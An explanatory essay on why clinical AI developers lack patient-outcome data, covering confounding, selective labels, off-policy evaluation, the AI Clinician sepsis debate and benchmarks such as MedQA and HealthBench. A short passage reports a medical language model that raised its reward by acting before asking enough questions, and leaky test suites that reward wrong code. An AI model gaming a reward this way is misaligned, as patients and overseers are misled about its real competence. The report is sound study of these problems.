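# Why AI developers lack patient-outcome data when they train clinical models, and how repeated evaluation tries to supply it

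## From a model's answer to a patient's health

A clinical AI model is a computer program that takes information about a patient and returns output meant to help with their care. Predictive models return a number, such as the chance that someone on a ward will get worse overnight. Large language models return text, and the same model may suggest a diagnosis in one conversation and draft a discharge letter in the next. Before release, people can check either kind against exam questions, old records or doctors' opinions, but they can't check whether using it will make patients healthier.

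A model's developer is the organisation that builds it, and its deployer is the clinic, hospital or company that puts it into use. The two often keep their records on different computers under different rules. During training, the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers over many examples so that its outputs score better on some measure. Deployment is the use of the model in real care, where its output can affect decisions. Before deployment, the developer usually runs benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with a scoring rule. Because the cases stay the same, the developer can quickly compare this month's model with last month's.

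A patient outcome is what happens to a patient's health, such as recovery, a hospital admission or death. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), defines a clinical outcome slightly more widely, as one that reflects how a person "feels, functions or survives". A doctor's opinion of an AI-written note is a proxy, a measure that stands in for the patient outcome because it is easier to get.

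Clinical researchers have long used surrogate endpoints, which are proxies they expect to predict a treatment's effect on the patient outcome. The FDA's *Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* gives blood pressure as an example. Many trials have shown that lowering systolic blood pressure lowers the risk of stroke, so a trial of a new drug can measure blood pressure instead and finish sooner, with fewer people. Between 2010 and 2012, the FDA approved 45 percent of new drugs based on a surrogate endpoint. The FDA also warns that some therapies improved a well-tested surrogate in one setting but proved useless or harmful in another, usually because they had other effects that the surrogate did not capture. Decades of trials support the use of blood pressure as a proxy, but an expert's rating of a chatbot's answer starts without such evidence.

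### Five steps, and how a correct answer fails at each

Suppose a 74-year-old woman takes warfarin, a blood thinner, for an irregular heartbeat. Her knee hurts, and her family doctor, who is running late, starts to prescribe naproxen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller. Taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding. A tool in the prescribing software checks the new order against her list of medicines and flags it as a likely mistake. The flag is correct and would score full marks on a benchmark.

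Coiera (2019), in *Assessing Technology Success and Failure*, lists the steps that must follow before such a flag can help her: someone interacts with the system, receives information from it, changes a decision and alters the care, and then the patient's outcome changes. Coiera calls this the information value chain and warns against assuming that a good result at one step carries over to the next.

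The flag can't help if the software shows it after the prescription has gone to the pharmacy, or in a side panel that the doctor keeps closed. Even if it appears in time and in view, the doctor may not read it. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cites rates above 90% at which clinicians override medication alerts, and describes how frequent false alarms make overriding a habit. The woman's doctor has already dismissed a dozen pointless warnings that day and dismisses this one too. Whether a correct flag works therefore depends partly on the incorrect flags that came before it, and a benchmark that scores cases one at a time cannot measure that effect.

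Perhaps the doctor does read it and keeps the prescription anyway. That could be a mistake, or it could be sound judgement if milder painkillers have failed, the woman cannot sleep, and the doctor plans a very short course with extra blood tests. The tool's score is the same in both cases.

Even if the doctor switches her to paracetamol, she may keep taking naproxen she has left over at home. Institutions also fail to carry out what they decide. Coiera gives counts from a computerised system, not an AI one, that sent cardiac rehabilitation teams reports on the quality of their care. Of 1,000 quality indicators in the reports, 614 showed a problem. The teams chose 379 of those for action but dealt with only 31, about 8% of the problems they had chosen and 3% of all the indicators. Patient outcomes changed in none of these cases. Coiera concludes that a better tool would not have changed the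 result, because the teams lacked the resources and leadership to act on what they already knew. A developer looking only at the quality of the reports would have missed this and worked on improving the reports instead.

The last step is the patient's own response. Most people who take this pair of drugs for a week or two do not have a serious bleed, so even after a perfect intervention the woman will most likely be exactly as well as she would have been without it. She could also still bleed from the warfarin alone. A benefit at this step is visible only across many patients, and sometimes barely even then. *Interventions to Address Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing for Older Primary Care Patients* (Persaud, Workentin and colleagues, 2025) pooled evidence from 118 randomised trials with 417,412 patients. Pharmacists ran many of the programmes tested, and about a quarter involved software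 that reviewed medication lists. The programmes did change prescribing, with patients ending up on an average of 9.4 medicines instead of 9.9. The risk of a hospital admission was 0.95 times that under usual care, with a plausible range from 0.89 to 1.02, and the risk of death was 0.94 times, with a range from 0.85 to 1.04. Both ranges are compatible with a modest benefit or with none. Most of the trials followed patients for only 6 to 12 months, and some of the medicines that patients stopped may never have been very dangerous.

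Even a correct warning can interfere with a patient's treatment. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of an alert that made it very hard to order warfarin together with a particular antibiotic, a combination that doctors have good reason to avoid. Some patients who needed the antibiotic got it late, and others had their warfarin stopped by accident. The researchers ended the trial early, although they did not link these events to worse patient outcomes.

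Researchers tend to measure the early steps, which are easier to count. Bell and colleagues gathered 69 studies of prescribing alerts, and 58 of them reported better prescribing. Only 11 reported patient outcomes (the review's abstract says 10), and 7 of those found an improvement. Most of the studies were weak, and only 8 of the 13 randomised trials found better prescribing, compared with 50 of the 56 studies with other designs. *How intervention studies measure the effectiveness of medication safety-related clinical decision support* (Lampe, Grosser and colleagues, 2024) found a similar imbalance in 32 studies from primary and long-term care, of which 31 measured something about the process of care and 11 measured harm to patients. A significant effect appeared in 9 of the 15 studies whose main measure concerned process, but in only 1 of the 5 whose main measure was harm. Five studies are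 too few to settle much, but the difference is what one would expect if some of the benefit is lost at each step.

Even less is known about whether clinicians act on advice from AI tools. In *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, Naye, Ouellet and colleagues (2026) searched for studies that compared these tools with ordinary care or older software, and found 11. The tools' effects on patients were limited and inconsistent. None of the 11 studies reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it, so when a tool failed to help, readers can't tell whether its advice was poor or clinicians didn't follow it.

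A tool can be worth having even if it doesn't improve patients' health. Coiera gives the example of a video consultation service meant to spare patients a journey, which succeeds if they no longer have to travel and nobody's health suffers. The same could be true of a model that saves a doctor an hour a day by drafting notes. But somebody still has to check patient outcomes to find out whether anyone's health has suffered.

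We can't check this for one person, because the woman with the sore knee lives through that month only once, either with the flag or without it. A randomised trial instead compares two groups of patients, assigning at random whose doctors see the flags so that the groups are otherwise alike on average. If the groups then differ in bleeding by more than chance would produce, the flags caused the difference. That result includes the effects of every step in the chain, even those nobody thought to measure.

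### Why coding models have it easier

The difficulty is easier to see by comparison with software, where AI models have improved very quickly. To train a coding model, a developer has it write a program, runs the program against a set of automatic tests, and rewards the model when the program passes. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that people in the field widely regard this pass-or-fail signal as the most reliable reward for such tasks, and that automated pipelines can build the tests in bulk. The whole process runs on a computer and, more importantly, tests the product itself, the same code that will later run for a customer.

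Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, call coding "sandboxable" because what happens in the test is a fair sample of what happens in use. Healthcare is different, they argue, because results depend on what patients and clinicians do, which a fixed set of cases captures badly if at all. In the warfarin example, a developer can test the flag as often as it likes during training, but no computer can simulate the outcome that matters, which is the woman's health over the next six months.

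Test suites also make mistakes when grading code. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines a popular set of programming problems whose tests accept some wrong solutions, and finds these errors by running the same solutions against stricter tests. The same wrong program is rewarded every time, so the errors don't average out over a long training run as random noise tends to. A program can also pass every test and still be something no customer wants. The coding signal is therefore only somewhat more accurate than the clinical one, but it is much easier to obtain. A developer who suspects that a test is too lenient can write a stricter one and rerun everything the same day, while a developer has no such way to check whether a clinical flag is preventing bleeds.

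Developers of medical models have still borrowed the recipe used for coding models. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, note that the medical versions reward a model for agreeing with reference answers, scoring guides or rules. They also tried simulating patients. Each simulated case has a hidden condition, a penalty for each question the model asks, and a hand-written formula for how good each final action is, so a computer can work out the best possible course exactly. When they rewarded a small medical language model only for its final action, its average score often rose even as it learned to act before asking enough questions. In one simulated emergency with abdominal pain, picked as an illustration, the trained model chose its final action after one finding, when the best course was to gather four. Murphy and Saenz do not offer the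 simulator as a test of clinical safety, since its designers decided what counts as a good outcome and a high score shows only that a model meets their definition.

*Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI* recommends using benchmarks to find promising models but not to justify deployment, because many systems with high accuracy on old data have failed in practice, while others with modest scores have helped patients. This seems right, but the developer still doesn't know how the shortlisted models affect patients' health.

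### Three reasons an outcome can be missing

"The developer has no outcome data" can describe three quite different situations.

The outcome may not exist yet, because before release no patient has been treated by a doctor who saw the tool's flags. Old records include many bleeds, but those patients were treated without the tool. What would have happened with it is a counterfactual outcome, meaning the result of a decision nobody made. Better access to hospital databases would not supply this information, which is created only when doctors use the tool.

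The outcome may also be slow to appear. Once doctors start to see the flags, a bleed might occur in the third week, while kidney damage from years of painkillers might take a decade to show. The studies that Naye and colleagues found lasted about 1 to 12 months. Raman and colleagues concede that some outcomes can be tested only over long periods, so developers have to rely on proxies in the meantime. If a developer replaces its model every few months, slow results will describe a tool that nobody uses any more.

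The outcome may also be recorded but never reach the developer. The woman bleeds while visiting her sister and goes to an emergency department in another town. That hospital records the bleed, the family practice's software holds the log of the dismissed flag, and the company that built the tool has neither. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, ask that anyone bringing AI into care connect the model's output to a defined user, a decision, an action and a measurable outcome. This is partly a record-keeping task, since someone has to document each link and someone needs permission to combine the records.

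Data on the same bleed can be missing in all three ways. In March, when the developer is training the model, the bleed does not exist. In May, the doctor has dismissed the flag and the bleed has not happened yet. By July, it is recorded in a file that the developer will never open. Filling the first gap requires putting the tool into real use under some kind of protection. The second requires waiting, or finding a surrogate endpoint good enough to make waiting unnecessary. The third requires getting organisations to share records.

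Repeated evaluation is the main proposal for supplying the missing patient-outcome data. Developers and deployers test the model repeatedly, rather than once before release, in conditions increasingly close to ordinary care, and use each round's findings to improve the next version. But retesting on the same records cannot add outcomes that never occurred, and more frequent testing cannot make slow outcomes, such as kidney failure, appear sooner. Which of the three gaps can repeated evaluation repair?

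## Why existing records cannot show what a new tool will do

Existing records of patients who took warfarin with a painkiller show which of them bled, but not what the prescribing flag would have changed.

Let X stand for what the software holds about a patient, such as her age, her medicines and her blood tests. The model f turns this into an output f(X), here a flag or no flag. D is the decision the doctor then takes, and Y(d) is the outcome the patient would have if the decision were d. The value of deploying the model is

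V(f) = E[Y(D(X, f(X)))]

where E stands for the average over the patients the tool will meet. If Y is 1 for a patient who goes six months without a serious bleed and 0 for one who doesn't, V(f) is the share of patients who avoid a bleed. Subtract the share who would avoid one with doctors working unaided, and what remains is the benefit of the flag.

A developer with an archive can calculate f(X) for every patient in it in an afternoon, but cannot get D from it. The doctors made the archived decisions without seeing this flag, and the files do not show what they would have decided with it. The archive also gives only part of Y(d). If the woman took naproxen and bled, her file gives Y(naproxen), but her Y(paracetamol) is a counterfactual outcome, which nobody will ever observe. A bigger archive has more patients, but the same two pieces of information are missing for each of them.

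Another patient's outcome can sometimes stand in for the missing Y(d), since someone like her presumably did get paracetamol. Whether the substitution is fair depends on why that patient got it.

### When sicker patients get the treatment

In an invented example, 1,000 people have a serious infection, and half of them are severely ill. Doctors give a drug to most of the severe cases and few of the mild ones.

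| | Received the drug | Died | Went without | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Mildly ill | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| Everyone | 500 | 165 (33%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

The drug lowers the risk of death in both groups. In the bottom row alone, it appears to nearly double the risk because the people who received it were already more likely to die, which is why they received it. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication.

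An analyst who knows how ill each patient was can correct for this by applying each group's death rates to everyone in that group. If all 1,000 had received the drug, 225 would have died (200 severe cases and 25 mild ones). If none had, 300 would have died. But the doctor may have judged severity from the colour of the patient's skin or the way she answered a question, and recorded none of it. Then the analyst has only the bottom row. A review of sepsis tools, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, notes that models trained on such records rely on the assumption that there are no unmeasured influences of this kind, which "is rarely true".

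The same pattern can mislead learning algorithms. Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, has been the favourite test case. Doctors have to decide every few hours how much intravenous fluid to give and what dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) applied reinforcement learning, which looks for the sequence of decisions with the highest eventual reward, to records of these choices. The resulting policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Almost all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died, so the algorithm selected an approach that doctors had hardly ever tried.

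Confounding can also make an algorithm look better than it is. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained a program to choose blood-thinning treatment for 44,894 Korean stroke patients and scored it mainly by how disabled patients were three months later. In one version of the scoring, the program's choices did slightly better than the doctors', a difference that chance was very unlikely to produce (p = 0.0002). The result also passed a standard check for hidden confounders. But disability at three months depends heavily on how severe the stroke was, and information from before treatment explained about 70% of the variation in disability. When Rhee subtracted the part of each outcome that this information predicted and repeated the evaluation, three-quarters of the advantage disappeared and the remainder was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The subtraction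 may have removed some real benefit too, perhaps as much as 27% by Rhee's estimate, but adding that back still leaves an effect too small to matter to a patient.

### Results that exist only for some patients

A doctor's decision often determines whether a patient's outcome is recorded at all. Suppose 1,000 people come to an emergency department with chest pain. Doctors order a blood test for heart damage in 200 of them, and 40 tests come back positive. The other 800 people have no result, so the number with heart damage could be anywhere from 40 to 840.

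This is the problem of selective labels, where a label is the answer a model learns to predict. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes how past decisions prevent us from seeing the true outcome in certain cases. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from laboratory testing, diagnosis, hiring and child welfare. A developer who counts the 800 untested people as healthy will train a model to reproduce the doctors' choices about whom to test. If the doctors rarely suspect heart trouble in young women, the model will learn that young women rarely have it, and it will appear accurate when tested on the same records.

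Excluding the untested people doesn't solve this, because doctors didn't choose whom to test at random. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that the standard statistical corrections often fail here even when the record holds everything the decision-maker knew. One reason is that if doctors agree never to test a certain kind of patient, the record has no test results for patients of that kind. The problem is harder when the doctor saw something the record lacks. For that situation, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives a range of possible answers. It reaches a single answer only by assuming that the recorded data account for who has a label and that every kind of patient had some chance of getting one.

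Many people who survive a cardiac arrest arrive in hospital in a coma, and their families and doctors must decide whether to continue life support. If they withdraw it, the patient dies, and the record cannot show whether the patient would have woken up. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 such patients in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*. For 1,429 of them, the outcome was unknowable, either because treatment had stopped or because something else, such as organ failure, had intervened. Earlier developers often labelled these deaths as failures to recover. A model trained on those labels largely learns to predict when doctors withdraw treatment. A doctor who trusts its predictions of poor recovery will withdraw treatment from similar patients, who will then die as predicted.

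Shen and colleagues instead had estimates from three to five experts of each patient's chances if treatment had continued. Models that ranked the patients with known outcomes about equally well gave quite different predictions for the others, and bringing predictions closer to the experts' estimates generally made them less accurate for the patients with known outcomes. The experts may be wrong, but there is no way to find out, and an ordinary accuracy score leaves out the patients whose outcomes are unknown.

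Doctors' judgements get into a model's inputs as well as its labels. For example, a doctor may order a lactate test because a nurse thinks a patient looks unwell. The order is often a sign that someone suspects sepsis, so the model's estimate of the risk rises. The order really was in the record at the time, but the higher estimate reflects what staff already suspected. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of an early sepsis model from Epic, a company that sells electronic health records. The model's AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't, was 0.62 when evaluators used all its predictions from before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, when they excluded predictions made after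 the first sign that staff were planning treatment.

Some of that fall may reflect the change in which patients and hours were counted. In a similar test, an updated Epic model fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90, so not every sepsis model depends this much on what its users do. Still, accuracy that comes from the staff's own actions adds little to V(f), because the doctor has already begun to make decision D by the time the output changes.

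### Finding past patients who happened to get the new care

A developer whose model recommends treatments can also use off-policy evaluation, which estimates the value of one policy, meaning a rule for choosing treatments, from records of care under a different policy. The method gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the model would have advised.

With a single decision this is simple. If doctors give a certain treatment to one in four patients of a certain kind, and the new policy would give it to all of them, each patient who received it counts four times, once for herself and three times for the similar patients who got something else. With a series of decisions, the analyst works out this ratio at every step and multiplies the ratios together. The result is the importance weight:

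w = [p_new(a₁|s₁) / p_doc(a₁|s₁)] × [p_new(a₂|s₂) / p_doc(a₂|s₂)] × … × [p_new(a_T|s_T) / p_doc(a_T|s_T)]

Here s is the patient's recorded condition at a step, a is the treatment she received, and p_new and p_doc are the probabilities that the new policy and the doctors would choose that treatment for someone in that condition. The policy's estimated value is the average of each patient's outcome multiplied by her weight. This estimate is accurate if there are enough patients and the record contains every confounder.

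Estimating a new policy's results by reweighting past records requires a very large number of patients. If the policy always picks one treatment for a given condition, a patient whose past care differed from it even once gets a weight of zero. Suppose past care agrees with the policy with probability 0.7 at each of 20 steps. The probability of agreement at all 20 is about 0.0008, so only about 8 patients in 10,000 match throughout, and each has a weight of roughly 1,250. If one of those eight had died instead of going home, the estimated death rate would be about 12 percentage points higher.

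Statisticians summarise the problem with the effective sample size,

ESS = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N)² / (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_N²)

which is roughly the number of equally weighted patients that would give an estimate as precise. With eight equal weights and 9,992 zeros it is exactly 8. Agreement of 0.9 at each step would leave about 1,200 matching patients, which is workable, but a policy that close to what doctors already do has less room to improve on them.

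Real figures are about as bad. In the sepsis records that Gottesman and colleagues used, an average of 25 out of 3,855 test patients had a weight above zero. Even for a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment, the number was only 167. The patients who matched the learned policy were also unusual. They stayed in intensive care for an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for patients in general, because a short stay offers fewer chances to disagree with the policy. In one version of the analysis, never treating anybody came out as the best policy, because the only patients who matched it were those whose doctors had seen no need for fluids or vasopressors, and most of them did well. In Rhee's stroke registry, the effective sample size was 0.21% of the patients, or about 94 people.

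Analysts can steady the estimate by rescaling the weights to add up to one, which reduces noise but adds some bias. They can also use doubly robust methods, which combine the weights with a second model that predicts outcomes directly. These methods help, but *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) points out that they still contain the weights and so depend on the effective sample size. A third option is to drop the weights and rely on predicted outcomes alone, but analysts must then trust the model's predictions about treatments that hardly anyone received. Rhee found that the learning programs' predictions of their own value were 5 to 131 times as high as those of a model fitted separately to evaluate them.

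### The AI Clinician

In October 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues published the best-known attempt to learn treatment from records, *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, in *Nature Medicine*. Their reinforcement-learning system recommended doses of fluid and vasopressor. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, they trained it on 17,083 intensive-care patients from hospitals in Boston, cutting each stay into four-hour blocks and sorting the patient's condition in each block into one of 750 states. They reported that the AI's policy had a reliably higher estimated value than the doctors' own. In an independent set of patients, mortality was lowest where doctors' doses matched the AI's advice.

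That last finding is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Gottesman and colleagues had already shown how easily it can arise. Their paper came out five months earlier, and three of its authors, Komorowski, Celi and Aldo Faisal, also worked on the AI Clinician. They plotted mortality against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose a learned policy recommended, and got a U shape with the fewest deaths where the gap was zero. They got much the same U for a policy that picked doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. This happens because sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often. Most of the recommended doses were tiny next to the largest doses in the records, so for almost any policy, the patients whose doses were far from the recommendation were the very sick ones.

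In February 2019, *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, 2019) publicly challenged the AI Clinician. Among other objections, it reported that a policy of giving no drugs outperformed the doctors in most runs. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They agreed that the method evaluates a no-drug policy only on the healthiest patients, but denied that this explained their own result, because the AI Clinician did not avoid drugs. On average it recommended more vasopressor and less fluid than the doctors gave. They also objected that the critics had used a different model and a much smaller group of patients, all of whom had received both treatments.

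These points are fair and rule out the crudest explanation, but they don't establish that better treatment caused the estimated advantage. The reply also stressed that the system avoided rare treatments, since in 513 of the 750 states more than 5% of patients had received the recommended one. That is common enough for learning about a single decision, but very little over a whole stay. If a policy chose treatments given to 5% of patients three times in a row, only one patient in 8,000 would match it. There was less disagreement about what should happen next. Komorowski and colleagues wrote that the system was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and needed testing on new patients first.

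Progress towards that has been slow. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, tested the system against four hazards that can arise in sepsis treatment. A registry entry, Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, describes a 64-participant study in which senior intensive-care doctors evaluate the system as it runs in real time.

Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) tested the general approach the AI had favoured, without using any AI. They randomly assigned 1,000 people with septic shock, a severe form of sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure, to early vasopressors with restricted fluid or to more fluid with later vasopressors. The early-vasopressor group received about 1.1 litres less fluid in the first day. By day 90, the median patient in each group had spent 76 days alive and out of hospital, and the plausible range for the difference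 was from 2.7 days worse to 2.7 days better. Fluid on the lungs was less common with early vasopressors (0.6% of patients against 5.0%). The trial makes it harder to believe that a general shift towards vasopressors would have saved many lives. It does not refute the AI Clinician, which was supposed to choose differently for different patients, because a strategy that makes no difference on average may still suit some of them.

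Developers have continued to publish sepsis policies with encouraging estimates. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* reports on a model that recommended starting one vasopressor earlier. Following its advice was associated with lower mortality, though confounding could again be responsible. The latest policies use language models. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) used one to propose doses and a second model, trained on survival, to choose among them. On 500 patients from the Boston records, the policy's estimated value was 0.214 higher than the doctors', on a scale from −1 to +1. At a hospital in Beijing, the gain was smaller and compatible with zero. Pei and colleagues say that these figures are not changes in mortality, and that the effective sample size was low for every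 policy that departed from their estimate of what doctors do. Eight years after the AI Clinician, they too ask for evaluation on new patients. According to Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, most studies in the field still concentrate on developing models.

### What good observational studies can and cannot supply

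Old records are still useful for learning about treatment. Despite their warnings, Gottesman and colleagues call these records a gold mine and think it would be unethical to ignore them. In *Position*, Kaul and Khurshid (2026) criticize developers of medical AI for neglecting real treatment outcomes, and they want observational databases to play a much larger part in both training and testing.

The most disciplined way to use such databases is target trial emulation. Researchers write down the randomised trial they would run if they could, including who could enter, which treatments they would compare, when follow-up would start and which outcome would count. Then they find people in the records who would have met the entry rules and follow each person's records from the day they would have entered the trial.

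This prevents some mistakes. Suppose someone compares patients who took naproxen alongside warfarin for three months to patients who stopped naproxen earlier. A woman who stopped because she bled in the second week counts as a short-term user, which makes long-term use look safer than it is. In an emulated trial, she belongs to the group that started naproxen from the first day, and her bleed is counted in that group. The researchers then adjust for differences between the groups, much as in the table above.

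The adjustment works if the record contains the important confounders and doctors treated similar patients differently. In the invented example, the calculation relied on the 100 severely ill people who went without the drug. If doctors had treated all 500 severely ill people, no adjustment could have shown what the drug did for them. Both conditions are often reasonable assumptions for ordinary prescribing. One family doctor prescribes naproxen and another paracetamol largely out of habit, and the most important confounders, such as age, kidney function and earlier bleeds, are usually on file. Differences in habit can also help with selective labels. If one emergency doctor tests nearly everyone with chest pain, her results are a clue to what her colleagues are missing.

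A careful observational study might well establish Y(d). Suppose it finds that switching from naproxen to paracetamol prevents 10 serious bleeds for every 1,000 patients on warfarin. The developer of the flag still doesn't know D, the decision doctors will make when they see it. If every doctor makes the switch, 1,000 correct flags prevent 10 bleeds. If nine in ten doctors dismiss the flag, 1,000 correct flags prevent about one, or perhaps none if the doctors who act on it are those whose patients were at little risk anyway. Off-policy evaluation has the same gap, because it estimates E[Y(f(X))], the average outcome if everybody did what the model recommended, and doesn't account for how doctors respond to the recommendation.

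Assuming that doctors always follow a tool's advice does not give an upper limit on how well they will do with it. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, first evaluated a sepsis model on the records of 6,928 patients. Its policy scored better than the doctors' own overall, but in some kinds of complex case the advantage disappeared and the estimates tended to favour the doctors. The researchers then gave 228 American critical-care physicians a set of complex cases on paper and had a panel of experts grade their choices. Always following the model's single recommendation would have produced the best treatment in 31.8% of decisions. Physicians who saw that recommendation chose the best treatment in 56.3%, often by moving one step away from bad advice. Physicians without any AI did so in 47.1%,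 and the difference between these two groups could be due to chance. An estimate that assumed full obedience would therefore have been far too pessimistic about these decisions, while in the warfarin example it would be far too optimistic. A developer cannot tell from the records alone which kind of error to expect.

Once a tool is in use, existing records can help show what its next version will do. A clinic that has run a flag for a year has a log of D for that flag, which provides some evidence about the new one if the two are similar. However, the tool has partly caused the outcomes in those records, which creates other complications.

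### How long an outcome takes

Even when a tool is in use and every decision is recorded, patient outcomes take time to appear, and how long depends on the condition. Doctors can tell within days whether a bladder infection has responded to an antibiotic. For sepsis, researchers commonly wait 90 days, since patients can leave intensive care and still die of the damage. Enrolment adds more time. Peake and colleagues needed only 90 days of follow-up per patient, but they enrolled their first patient in October 2021 and their last in November 2025, and published in June 2026.

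Cancer screening takes much longer to evaluate. When a tool finds a small tumour on a scan, the question is whether the patient will live longer than she would have if someone had found it later. An untreated tumour may take many years to kill, so even a good tool makes hardly any difference to deaths at first. Counting tumours is quicker, but some of the extra ones would never have caused trouble, and treating those can only do harm. During a decade of follow-up, the patient also changes doctors, moves house and benefits from new drugs, which makes it harder to connect her health with one scan.

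Early measurements are appealing when the final outcome takes a long time to observe. In a critique of the AI Clinician, Jeter argued that it should give more weight to short-term goals such as keeping blood pressure up, which a computer can check within hours. Komorowski and colleagues defended using 90-day survival by citing trials in which treatments aimed at blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels had resulted in worse long-term survival.

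## What developers train and test on instead of outcomes

A developer that plans to release a model in the spring can't wait 90 days for each result, let alone ten years, so it scores the model on data available now. The options range from exam questions, which involve no patient, to laboratory tests on people who visited a clinic that morning. The right answers come from a different source in each case, but rarely from records of how patients fared.

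### Exam questions

MedQA, the most common of these tests, takes its questions from the United States medical licensing exam. Each question describes a patient in a paragraph and offers a few possible answers, and the score is the share of questions a model gets right. Examiners write each case to fit a chosen answer and leave out most irrelevant details, and the model never has to gather information itself. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the 100 most cited papers on medical language models and found that 60% relied on public benchmarks based on exams.

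Many tests of this kind no longer separate the best models. OpenAI's o1-preview had already reached 96% on MedQA by 2024, according to *Questioning Our Questions* (Kim and Yoon, 2025). In November 2026, the InclusionMed Collaboration reported rerunning eight medical benchmarks on eight current models (*InclusionMed*, 2026). It dropped three tests of medical knowledge because the top three models on each had scored at least 85 out of 100.

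High exam scores would still be useful if they predicted good work on real patients. Psychologists have the same worry about the construct validity of their own tests, the degree to which a test measures what its users think it measures. No instrument measures depression directly, so psychologists check a depression questionnaire by comparing its scores with psychiatrists' diagnoses, seeing whether its scores predict later episodes, and looking for symptoms that the questions omit.

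Alaa and colleagues tried similar checks on MedQA. They took questions whose answer was a drug or a diagnosis and matched each one to 10 notes from an academic hospital in which a doctor had recorded the same drug or diagnosis. Then they calculated

α = P(correct on the real case | correct on the matching exam question)

which would be close to 1 if exam success carried over. GPT-4 got 71% of the exam questions right but only 28% of the real cases, and its α was 0.29. Llama 3 did worse on the exam (54%) and better on the real cases (48%), with an α of 0.56. Across the seven models tested, α was only 1 to 14 percentage points above the model's ordinary accuracy on the real cases, so knowing that a model had answered the exam question told the researchers little.

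These models are now old, and newer ones might do much better. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, and two patients who need the same drug may otherwise have little in common. The right answer for a real case was what the doctor had written, so even this stricter test measured agreement with doctors at one hospital.

In a broader comparison, Kim and Yoon gathered 702 evaluations of 85 models from 168 studies and asked whether models that did well on benchmarks also did well in these evaluations. MedQA was the best predictor, with a Spearman correlation of 0.59, where 1 means the models rank in the same order on both tests and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The medical benchmarks correlated more closely with one another, at 0.79 on average.

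The 0.59 correlation is largely between exam scores and other test scores, so it doesn't measure the link between exam scores and patient care. Of the evaluations that Kim and Yoon counted as clinical performance, 66% were themselves multiple-choice tests and the rest were human ratings. More than three-quarters used written cases, quizzes or board exams. The correlation was weaker for communicating with patients and for managing their care overall, which suggests that exam scores are linked to patients' health less strongly than 0.59, although these data can't show how much less.

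### Conversations marked against a rubric

Since 2025, developers have increasingly graded what models write. In HealthBench, which OpenAI released that May, a model writes the next reply in a conversation about health, and a second model grades the reply against a rubric, a list of criteria written by doctors. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 doctors wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. Language models generated most of the conversations. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* lists HealthBench and its successor, HealthBench Professional, among the tests the company uses to measure progress in health.

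*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the scoring. Each criterion j has a weight w_j between −10 and +10, and z_j is 1 if the reply meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. A conversation's score is

score = (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_m z_m) / (sum of the positive weights)

and the model's overall score is the average across conversations. Suppose the woman with the sore knee asks a chatbot what she can take. An invented rubric gives 10 points for warning her about bleeding with naproxen, 6 for suggesting paracetamol and 4 for asking about her kidneys, and takes off 10 for telling her to stop her warfarin. A reply that gives the warning, suggests paracetamol and tells her to stop warfarin scores (10 + 6 − 10) / 20, or 0.3. A reply that only suggests paracetamol also scores 0.3. The second reply is incomplete, while the first could lead to a stroke.

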